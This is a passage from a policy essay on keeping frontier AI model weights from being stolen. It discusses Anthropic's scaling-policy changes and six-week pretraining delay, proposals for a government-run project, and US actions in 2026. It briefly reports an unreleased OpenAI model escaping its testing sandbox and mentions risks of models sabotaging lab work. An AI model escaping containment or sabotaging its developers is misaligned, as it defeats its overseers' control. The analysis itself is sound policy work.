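Others draw a more mixed lesson from the history. Ord (2022), in a study of the bomb's development for the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines cases where secrecy worked, failed and backfired. Gordin focuses on the forecasts. He points out that people who said "five years" in 1945 were often still saying it in 1947 and 1949, and that few specified whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile. He sees the same weaknesses in predictions about artificial general intelligence, where companies now hold the secrets that governments held then. A forecast that China will "have" a frontier model in a year is just as vague, since it could mean that Chinese agents will have copied the file, that China will have enough chips to run the model on a large scale,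 or that its developers will be able to train the next one.

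## The view that developers should not train what they cannot secure

Because a model that was never trained cannot be stolen, some people conclude that a developer should train only models that its security can protect. If it can keep out criminals but not intelligence services, it should not train a model that would be catastrophic in an intelligence service's hands. Anthropic committed to a rule of this kind in 2023 and withdrew the unconditional promise in February 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants governments to impose a similar rule on every frontier developer.

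The argument is that a developer can end a delay at any time but cannot get stolen weights back. A developer that waits when its weights would have been safe loses some months of revenue and research, and its users get the benefits late. If a theft would do enough harm, it makes sense to accept many unnecessary delays to prevent a single theft.

The rule would also change a company's incentives. When a company can train first and improve its security later, security competes for staff and money with work that brings in customers. Under the rule, weak security would delay the next model, so the people who most want that model would have a reason to pay for better security. This is part of why Amodei prefers making training wait for safeguards to capping research computing, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

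The rule's strictness depends on which thief the developer has to stop. No frontier developer says it can keep out a top-tier state attacker, so a ban on training anything such an attacker could steal would end frontier training today. A more workable version would base the required security on the danger each model poses and which attackers are most relevant to it. A model that helps a science graduate make a known pathogen is most dangerous in the hands of small groups, since a large state already has people who can do this. A model that can do the work of a whole AI laboratory is most valuable to the states with the best spies, so its developer would need security good enough to stop them.

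### Before training, internal use or release

A developer can hold a model back before training it, before letting its own staff use it, or before releasing it to customers. Anthropic did all three in 2026. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that the company paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which screen requests and answers, were not good enough. It also limited staff use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring, and it delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

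Only delaying pretraining prevents theft of the weights. Holding back a release stops customers from misusing the model, and limiting internal use reduces the chance that the model sabotages the company's work or speeds up its research too much, but in both cases the weights are already on the company's disks. Keeping a model off the public service may help somewhat by reducing the number of machines that hold a copy, but an intelligence service needs to reach only one of them.

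The developer needs the security in place before the training run starts. During a run, engineers regularly save the weights so that a hardware failure does not erase months of work. A copy saved near the end of the run has most of the finished model's ability. A company that waits for the final tests before improving its security may have had a dangerous file on its disks for weeks.

A developer can't test whether a model is dangerous until the model is at least partly trained. Before a run, it can only forecast the model's abilities from smaller models and the planned compute. Anthropic, in explaining its current policy, concedes that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. A developer could test saved copies during the run and stop when the results approach the limit of what it can secure, but it would then have to protect or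 delete the last copy. It would also have to stop well short of the limit, since a thief can make a model more capable with further training.

### Anthropic's promise and its withdrawal

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which set out levels of capability and the protections required at each. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's original wording, which said that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran Anthropic's safety procedures.

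Anthropic kept the commitment through several revisions. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described it as a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safety and security measures that would keep the risks acceptable. The promise directly addressed theft because it covered training as well as deployment, and security as well as safety.

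The promise depended on a security standard that Anthropic also wrote. Anthropic first applied the third level, ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. One purpose of that level was to make the weights harder to steal, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Eight days before the model's release, version 2.2 of its policy took effect and narrowed the standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have, or can request, lasting access to the systems that process the weights. There may be good reasons to deal with insiders separately. Still, a developer that sets its own standard can keep such a promise either by improving its security or by lowering the standard.

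In February 2026, Anthropic gave up the unilateral promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Its reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

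One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers of the company thought it had broken its commitments, and some concluded that safety promises from AI labs were worthless.

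The current policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still ties capability to security, but as a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic wants developers to make "a strong argument" that theft of their weights would not make catastrophe significantly more likely. The security this requires rises with the model's abilities:

| What the model can do | Whose misuse the developer should rule out | Security Anthropic thinks this would likely take |
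|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and fairly small teams | Precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control of outside software and updates |
| Stand in for the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind | Well-resourced groups as well | Roughly SL4, depending on the strongest plausible attackers |
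| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, including in AI | Anyone, including teams backed by top-tier states | Roughly SL4, adjusted in the same way |

The last row does not quite fit RAND's scale, on which only SL5 is meant to stop a state's top-priority operations. A model that could automate AI research would be an obvious target for such an operation. Anthropic makes the requirement somewhat flexible by tying it to the strongest attacker outside "a credible industry-wide safety regime". It says countries or companies inside such a regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights.

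Anthropic's plans are less strict than this view requires. For models that could help design new weapons, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and advice to policymakers on detecting and responding to the threat. For automated research, it promises "moonshot" projects to look for unusual ways of stopping the world's best-resourced attackers, but it does not promise to delay training until those projects succeed.

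Anthropic still makes one conditional promise to delay. If it has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It says it "will delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this" for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

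When this promise applies depends on the definition of "highly capable," which changed during 2026. In February the test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By July the test was whether a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly came from automation would also count. Even then, the promise applies only if Anthropic is clearly ahead, which may seldom be the case. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

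### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also matches capabilities to security. Its February 2025 version recommended security levels from RAND's scale, rising to about SL4 for a model that could fully automate the work of a team of AI researchers. The company addressed these recommendations to the field as well as to itself, arguing that one developer's security would be worth much less if others did not match it. The argument is reasonable for theft, since a spy who finds one laboratory well guarded can try another with a similar model.

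The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required adequate safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability. For "Critical" models, which could open up new routes to severe harm, it also required safeguards during development. Only the Critical rule could keep dangerous weights from being created, so OpenAI could keep a High model while it worked on safeguards for release. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

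OpenAI's leaders have since called for stronger limits. In November 2026, CEO Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that developers should defer training unless they could make an extremely strong case for human control (EconoTimes, *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control*, 2026). Later that month, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that going beyond each new capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place" (Deutscher, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*, 2026). Both statements are mainly about human control of AI. A model could pass a test of human control and still be easy to steal, so a rule meant to address theft would need a separate security test.

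Amodei proposes that the government block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". According to Deutscher, Amodei also wants auditors to stage simulated cyberattacks to test how well a laboratory protects its weights. This would remove the weakness in Anthropic's old promise, because the company would no longer judge its own security.

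### If someone else will build it anyway

The main objection to this view is that one developer's restraint may do little good if a rival will soon train an equally dangerous model. This was also Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much the benefit of restraint depends on whether a rival will soon train such a model.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to train a model. Let *p* be the probability that someone steals it, *H* the harm if they do, and *B* the benefit to the developer and the public from having the model. Let *q* be the probability that a rival soon builds the same thing even if this developer holds back. Assume that in that case the harm happens anyway, so the developer is responsible only for the harm its own model adds:

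added harm = *pH*(1 − *q*)

If *p* = 0.6, *H* = 100 and *B* = 30, the added harm is 60 × (1 − *q*), and the developer should train only if this is less than 30.

| Chance a rival builds it anyway (*q*) | Added harm | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | Hold back |
| 0.3 | 42 | Hold back |
| 0.5 | 30 | Break-even |
| 0.7 | 18 | Train |
| 0.9 | 6 | Train |

Training is far from worth the risk without a rival, but it is worth the risk at *q* = 0.7, even though the model is just as dangerous and just as likely to be stolen. At *q* = 0.7, even certain theft would raise the added harm only to 30, the break-even point. A developer that is confident enough about its rivals can therefore convince itself that theft doesn't matter.

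If the harm *H* were 1,000 instead of 100, the break-even point would move to *q* = 0.95, and the developer would have to be almost certain about its rivals before going ahead. If better security halved *p* to 0.3, training would at least break even without any rival. The rule is supposed to make the developer choose between waiting and improving security until training becomes worthwhile.

The calculation is biased towards training in one respect, because it treats the whole benefit as lost if the developer holds back. Some of it would be lost, including the developer's profits and its influence over how the industry behaves, but the public can still get new medicines or better software if a rival builds the same model. Benefits that would arrive anyway should be reduced by the same factor as the harm. If all the benefits were of this kind, the harm would be 60 × (1 − *q*) and the benefit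 30 × (1 − *q*), so holding back would be better at any *q* below 1. The objection that others will build the model is therefore strongest for benefits that only the developer would enjoy, and the developer has most reason to exaggerate those.

It also matters why the rival is close behind. A rival that can train its own frontier models may well build the same thing within months. One that keeps up by stealing or distilling other developers' models can't build it without a model to copy. For that rival *q* is low, and the leading developer would create the danger it expects by training the model.

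Some defenders of continued training go further and argue that a careful company would make things worse by stopping alone. RogerDearnaley makes this case in a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post of Amodei's announcement. If things have about an 80% chance of going well when a careful company builds advanced AI quickly, and only 60% when a competitor does, then the careful company should not stop on its own. This is a serious argument about accidents, but it is weaker against theft, because stolen weights give a less careful actor the model as well, perhaps sooner than it would otherwise have had one.

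Supporters of the limit can also reply that *q* depends partly on what developers choose to do. Suppose each of five developers thinks the other four each have an independent 30% chance of building the model soon. The chance that at least one of the four builds it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. The added harm from any one developer's training is then only about 14, so each has a reason to train, and by training they make the forecast come true. If all five kept an agreement to hold back, *q* would be zero and the added harm would be 60. Holding back would still be the better choice with one outsider, since *q* would be 0.3, but with two it would be 0.51, and the benefit of training would again slightly exceed the added harm.

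A law that covers every domestic developer could lower *q* in this way, and a treaty might do the same between countries. OpenAI accepts part of the argument. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company says that a laboratory holding back alone can lose ground, and that shared rules would let each laboratory know what its rivals have to do. Anthropic's policy includes promises that apply when the company can be confident that other developers are following the same recommendations. A developer that makes such a promise gives up little if nobody else joins, but the promise has no effect until others do, and one company can't easily check what another is training in private.

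Amodei (2026) thinks a company can also influence competitors by setting an example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes telling new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. After a few recruits have done so, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is drawing others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible, and he considers even Anthropic's own standards badly inadequate. In terms of the earlier example, a company's conduct may lower *q* while its progress raises it. Rivals can easily copy a hiring policy, but getting them to imitate a costly pause is much harder.

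### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that the main purpose was to gain time to protect the new model's weights better and to improve its alignment (how well it pursues the goals its developers intend). The company had decided that the next generation needed a higher standard of security and alignment than it had at the time. He said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. The six weeks apply to the model's training, although Johnson's article described them as a delay to a model's release.

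This is the clearest recent case of a developer holding back at the point where doing so can prevent theft. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees to safety work, having already moved dozens of other technical employees from the teams that advance its models to alignment and security, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Deutscher reports that Anthropic is also replacing outside components in its software with code written in-house, to make the weights harder to steal. Attackers can get into a well-guarded network through other companies' software, so this addresses a real weakness, though Anthropic's own code can have flaws too.

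Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and Amodei expects it to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Anthropic's existing models stay in service, and the delay doesn't protect them unless the new security measures also cover them. The company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The delay is voluntary. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed July's version 3.4 as its current policy, so the company has not restored its unilateral promise to pause.

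Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, a six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect appears to be so small mainly because research continues during the delay, and the run can use what researchers have learned by the time it starts.

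Amodei compares the delay with the gap between competitors, and Lifland's figure concerns when dangerous capabilities arrive, but neither judgement measures security. If Anthropic used the six weeks to close off several routes to its weights, the delay could be worthwhile even if it did not postpone dangerous capabilities at all. Lifland's estimate even supports the case for waiting, since it suggests that a developer can spend six weeks on security with little loss of progress. If security barely improves, however, the company will only have postponed the possible theft.

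Six weeks is also a short time for the task. Outside assessments in December put Anthropic around or below SL3, while the company itself recommends about SL4 for the most capable models. Replacing software and reassigning staff might stop some attackers sooner than that, but it would be surprising if a company rose a whole level on RAND's scale by January. In the earlier example, cutting *p* from 0.6 to 0.5 would lower the added harm at *q* = 0.7 from 18 to 15. That improvement is worth having, but the weights would still be far from safe.

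Anthropic's other new restriction drew more criticism. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei proposes a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic maintained it throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) wrote that the inadequacy of the offer nearly left him speechless. The wait does not protect against theft, because the finished weights exist throughout those 14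 days. A thief who took them on the first day could start using them for research before Anthropic did.

Lifland supports the direction of Amodei's proposals but thinks they do not go nearly far enough. The group wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. It also doubts that rules tying capability to safeguards are the best tool for now, and prefers to cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Lifland points out that, given the current science of risk assessment, officials will have to make contested judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to train. Security is probably easier to judge than alignment, since auditors can attack a network and see whether they get in. But if they fail, that is only weak evidence that an intelligence service with far more time and money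 would fail too.

Some readers doubted that Anthropic had given up anything. One commenter on LessWrong asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the time on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham. OpenAI has also reported pauses, at least one of which had a clearer trigger. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for testing. Because Anthropic's delay followed no such event, it is better evidence that a company will wait for security before something goes wrong, but it is also harder for outsiders to verify. Outside evaluators with what Amodei calls "employee-like access", including the testing organisation METR, may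 be able to see whether the pause was real. Anthropic still decides when security is good enough to start training.

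## The view that only a government-run project could keep the weights

Anthropic's delay is based on the hope that a company can protect its weights if it takes time to improve its security. Supporters of a government-run project doubt that any company could stop a state that made stealing the weights its top priority. They assume that weights will be stolen from companies but not from governments, so they want the government to take charge of the most capable models, or at least guard them.

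### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for this view in Situational Awareness, published in June 2024. He predicts that companies will soon build a model that can do AI research by itself. A country that stole it could use copies of it to build better models, even if its own developers had been far behind. Once governments understand this, he argues, AI will become the top priority of every intelligence agency. He expects China to commit billions of dollars, thousands of people and possibly special forces to the effort.

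Aschenbrenner thinks companies could cope with ordinary industrial spying. Some trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation, and AI labs could copy their methods. But he does not believe a company can withstand a state's full effort. Russian hackers stole emails from Microsoft's executives, along with government emails that Microsoft hosted. Even a theft that needs none of a state's resources can succeed. Prosecutors say an employee at Google, which Aschenbrenner considers perhaps the best defended of the AI labs, took AI code by pasting it into a notes app on his work laptop and uploading the notes as PDFs.

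The claim that a government could protect the weights better than private companies rests mainly on the opinion of one unnamed security expert. The expert told Aschenbrenner that even after a crash programme by private companies, China could probably still steal the weights if that were its first priority, and that only something like a government project could reduce the probability of theft to below 10%.

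Aschenbrenner does not explain how the expert reached this estimate or what period it covers. The period matters because if a government project had a 9% chance of losing its weights each year, and each year's risk were independent, the chance of at least one loss in five years would be 38%. The expert was also comparing a company that has done everything it can with a government AI project, and nobody has seen either.

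Aschenbrenner wants the work to start early because this kind of security takes years to build. If the United States begins only when a dangerous model is almost ready, it will have to choose between going ahead, which he thinks would hand the model to China, and waiting while its lead disappears.

### The powers a state could add

Aschenbrenner thinks only a government can vet employees intensely enough, threaten them with prison for leaking, and guard data centres like its most secure military bases. He also thinks only a government can draw on the knowledge of agencies such as the NSA, which understand how network attacks work because they carry them out against other states.

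Some of these powers add less than they seem to. Stealing trade secrets is already a crime, as the Google case shows. Secrecy laws could extend the threat of prison to employees who leak for other reasons, but they would not deter a hacker working from Beijing. The NSA mainly does signals intelligence, which means intercepting foreign communications, something no company can lawfully do. This could be more valuable, because the agency might learn of an operation from the attacker's side before anything happened at the lab.

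Isolation would probably make the biggest difference. Aschenbrenner wants data centres to be "air-gapped", with no connection to outside networks, and researchers to work in the sealed rooms that the US government uses for classified material. According to AI Frontiers, these rooms have thick concrete walls and armed guards, with phones and fitness trackers banned from some areas. Aschenbrenner would apply the same rules to the computers that run a finished model, which he expects to outnumber the ones that train it.

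A model kept this way could not serve the public over the internet. Nevo, of the RAND study, told AI Frontiers that there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract its weights. Cryptographers have spent decades learning to use a secret key millions of times without revealing it, but AI developers have no comparable experience. A government might accept a model that only a few thousand people with security clearances could use, but a company that depends on customers' fees could hardly accept that limit on its best product.

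Most of these measures do not require the government to run the lab. The NSA can brief a company and test its defences, and the law can require clearances and guards, as it already does for defence contractors. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, for example, Arnold (2025) proposes leaving low-risk models unregulated but putting the most dangerous ones in secure data centres that the government audits, treating the methods for building them as state secrets, and requiring federal clearances for their staff. He thinks a full Manhattan Project may not be necessary. So even if Aschenbrenner is right that companies need state powers, this is a stronger argument for state involvement than for state control.

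### Gladstone AI's investigation

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), from the consultancy Gladstone AI, is a much more detailed study of what a national project would need. It draws on a year's work, more than 100 interviews with people such as lab researchers, former intelligence officers, special forces veterans and data-centre builders, and an inspection of an AI data centre with former special forces operators. By the time it was published, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI".

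Their evidence about companies is alarming but hard to check. During an earlier investigation, lab insiders told them that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. A former defence official thought that China had almost certainly penetrated all the labs. A former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws that together would have let someone access and copy the company's most valuable weights unnoticed. He said that managers knew about the flaws and left them unfixed for months.

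All of these witnesses are anonymous, and the public copy of the study has long redactions. Regular thefts of weights would already make the theft assumption a fact, but Harris and Harris name no model, thief or date. The researcher's story is more specific, though it supports only the claim that an employee could have taken the weights, not that anyone did.

The study is more useful on how hard the problem would be for a government. An expert who works with the labs estimated that even SL4 would take at least a year and a half to two years, and that SL5 would almost certainly need new data centres. Several teams studying whether an existing site could be upgraded to the necessary level had provisionally concluded that it could not.

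Hardware is one reason. A Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70% of the small controller chips that monitor servers. These chips keep running when the server is switched off and can read the firmware that starts it. A spy service that tampered with them could bypass most of the server's defences. Harris and Harris also watched a demonstration in which attackers worked out the architecture of a small model from the power its hardware consumed. Copying the weights of a large model is much harder, but their study suggests that some states may have methods that could do so under certain conditions.

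The recommended project would therefore start with a new site far from any city. It would need a counterintelligence team that attacks foreign spy operations instead of waiting for them, and protection against sabotage, partly because a wrecked data centre could force the work into a less secure one. It would also have to be secure before it tried to move fast, because without security, according to the study, American progress would strengthen China at least as much as the United States.

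However, Harris and Harris do not want government officials to run the research. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists they consulted, including some in government, doubted that the government could manage such a project day to day. Harris and Harris suggest that the Department of Energy supervise the project and its security, while existing companies do the technical work. Private investors would share the returns, since the government would struggle to pay for everything. The largest data-centre companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of the US government's discretionary budget.

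A national project would change where researchers worked and who monitored them, but many of them would come from the labs. Any spies already among them would come too, unless the project's vetting caught them.

### Whether a government could keep the secret

Governments have lost many secrets. Aschenbrenner's examples of what hackers can do include the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government and the penetration of an air-gapped nuclear weapons programme. He admits that the government's record is imperfect, but replies that nobody else has the experience or infrastructure to protect secrets this important. This is a good reason to expect a government to protect the weights better than a company would, but it does not show that a government would protect them well enough.

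Agencies can learn from security failures. Anne Neuberger became the NSA's chief risk officer after Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked many of its documents. She told AI Frontiers that the agency came to see trusted insiders as a real threat. It began to require two people to approve sensitive actions, monitored staff for unusual behaviour and carried out independent audits. These precautions also make sense against weight theft, but a company could adopt all of them without becoming part of the state.

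The government's vetting is also weaker than Aschenbrenner suggests. Security professionals told Harris and Harris that the top-secret clearance process is slow and overlooks useful information. For example, an investigator may miss a criminal record if the applicant has moved to another county. The study recommends a better process, possibly using private firms, which is odd if vetting is one of the main reasons to involve the state.

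Another argument for a single project does not depend on the government being better at security than companies. Suppose three companies have equally capable models, and each has an independent 30% chance of losing its weights. The chance that at least one loses them is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A single project with the same security would have a 30% chance. Spies would concentrate on that project instead of dividing their attention among three companies, which would raise its risk, but centralising would still help unless it pushed that risk above about 66%. The argument holds only if the companies stop training models of the same quality, because otherwise the government project would just add a fourth target.

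### Foreign researchers and slower work

A senior researcher at one leading lab told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at frontier labs were born abroad, and that a fairly high share were Chinese nationals. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that nearly half of the world's top AI researchers come from China, based on where they earned their first degree. Ordinary background checks take months or years, and investigators may be unable to complete them for many of these people.

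Supporters of a national project admit this drawback. Harris and Harris suggest expanding a programme that lets American national laboratories give foreigners limited access to sensitive work. They also report that Chinese intelligence pressures people, including some American citizens, through their relatives in China. A ban on foreign nationals would therefore exclude many loyal researchers and still miss some people under pressure. It might even lead good researchers to work for the rival.

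Dean Ball, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would sooner join a start-up than move to rural North Dakota. Harris and Harris expect many of the best to accept isolation because they regard the work as a calling. Secrecy would also slow down the people who stayed. Harris and Harris say that falling behind China through excessive security would be as bad as falling behind through theft, and they propose that the government help pay for software that makes secure work less cumbersome.

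Aschenbrenner argues that slowing down for security hurts a single company more than it hurts the country. A company that accepts a 10% slowdown may lose customers to a less careful competitor. If all American labs accept it, the country keeps 90% of its pace and can protect its discoveries, which he thinks rivals would otherwise get immediately.

The comparison is persuasive if the slowdown is about 10% and the security works. But the 10% is an illustration, and nobody has measured how much frontier research would slow down in sealed rooms, without the internet or most open-source software. If the slowdown were closer to half, and a determined spy service could still get in, the country would have given up a lot of progress for partial protection.

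### Provoking rivals and concentrating power

Everyone who discussed a national project with Harris and Harris agreed that it would use too much electricity to hide. China would know about it from the start, and would probably speed up its own work and try to disrupt the American project. Harris and Harris reply that China is already racing, and that a private company close to superintelligence would alarm it just as much.

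That reply is weaker for the kind of project they recommend. Chinese leaders might see an American company's progress as commercial, at least for a while, but they could hardly see a military-style programme that way if it were designed partly to attack foreign AI projects. The secrecy that protects the weights would also make it harder for the United States to convince China that the project was defensive.

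A successful project would also give a few people a great deal of power. Harris and Harris accept this, and point out that good security makes it worse, because only a small group can know what the project is doing. They want several leaders from different parts of the project to approve major decisions, and cite the nuclear chain of command as an example of balancing security, speed and democratic accountability. They would also give overseers direct contact with researchers, protect whistleblowers, and make it possible to halt the work if security or oversight were failing. These checks would have to be in place before a superintelligence existed, since a group that already controlled one might be able to evade them.

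Private labs have the same problem in a milder form. One former OpenAI researcher told the pair that the company's board only pretended to oversee it, though some current employees disagreed. But several competing companies can limit each other's power, and the government can regulate all of them. If the government directs the only frontier project, it has to regulate itself, and secrecy would keep much of the evidence from the courts, the press and most of Congress. Even someone who trusts the government to protect the weights may have good reason not to give it sole use of them.

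### What the US government had done by December 2026

The American government took several steps on AI in 2026, but none created a government-run project or dealt directly with weight theft.

The most forceful step came on 12 June, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government was reportedly worried that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, which would give users access to the models' full hacking ability.

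On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, in a letter quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the department lifted the controls altogether four days later. OpenAI had also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request.

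These controls governed who could lawfully use a model, which would not stop a spy from stealing one. The restriction most relevant to theft was the one on foreign employees, some of whom might be pressured by their home governments. The department dropped that restriction within two weeks, which is consistent with the warnings that the labs depend heavily on such staff. An earlier regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, had covered the export of weights, but Mayer Brown notes that the Trump administration decided not to enforce it.

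The episode is better evidence of how much control the government already has over private labs. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* in Just Security called the breadth of the order unprecedented. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. If officials can shut down a company's best model with a letter, they can probably press it hard to improve security. But their legal authority is uncertain. Commerce had long held that using software remotely was not an export, and one of Anthropic's customers sued.

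Cooperation between the labs and the intelligence agencies has also grown. Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, cites reports that Anthropic placed about half a dozen engineers with the NSA to work on offensive hacking. That arrangement helps the agency attack foreign networks, whereas supporters of a national project want the agency to help defend the company's own networks.

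On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a board committee. The controls are meant to catch dangerous abilities and models that break into other systems. None of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, requires protection against people breaking in to steal a model. An auditor might choose to look at weight security, but the accord creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. The accord leaves the companies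 in charge of their own security, which is close to the opposite of a government-run project.

Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission will lead it. Clayton's position would make the force a natural place to coordinate protection for the labs. But its announced task is to consult groups ranging from AI companies to religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It is unclear whether the force will address weight theft at all, and consulting is very different from running guarded data centres.

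IFP, a Washington think tank, made the proposal that deals most directly with theft. In 2026 it recommended that the defence department, the intelligence agencies and other bodies agree on rules for protecting weights and test those rules in a government facility built to SL4 or SL5. If a company's model turned out to be unusually dangerous, the company could move the weights there. IFP cites RAND estimates of $37–50 million for a small trial version and $277–345 million for a larger one. The larger figure is about a thousandth of what the biggest data-centre companies expected to spend in 2025.

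The facility is cheap partly because it would only run finished models, while companies would still train them elsewhere. A thief might therefore steal a copy of the weights before they reached the facility. To prevent this, the government would also have to protect the training run, which would require a much larger secure site and bring back most of the difficulties of a national project. The small facility could still be worth building, because it would show what SL5 costs in practice and give the NSA a real site to attack.

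## The view that rivals must agree or deter each other because no lead can be kept

Supporters of a government-run project want to keep a lead through better security. Others think countries shouldn't rely on a lead if spies can reach any model. If American and Chinese agencies can each copy the other side's models, a more capable model built by either country also arms its rival, so neither can make itself safe by getting ahead. Each country's safety then depends on what the other government does with much the same model. Those who hold this view want the two countries to agree on limits or deter each other from pressing ahead.

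Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that countries gain no lasting advantage by dropping safety rules to move faster, because AI capabilities spread too quickly. Abiri cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Rivals can close such a gap through their own research as well as by theft, so the argument would hold even if every laboratory were secure.

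Some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, short-lived, and they find this reassuring. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) mention this view in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* but are less reassured. They point out that governments that merely fear a first strike may be quick to attack in a crisis. Thieves also hide what they have taken, so the race may continue after the lead is gone, with the victim spending and negotiating as if it were still ahead.

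### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two beliefs held by people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. The paper does not defend either belief, but argues that anyone who holds both should oppose the race.

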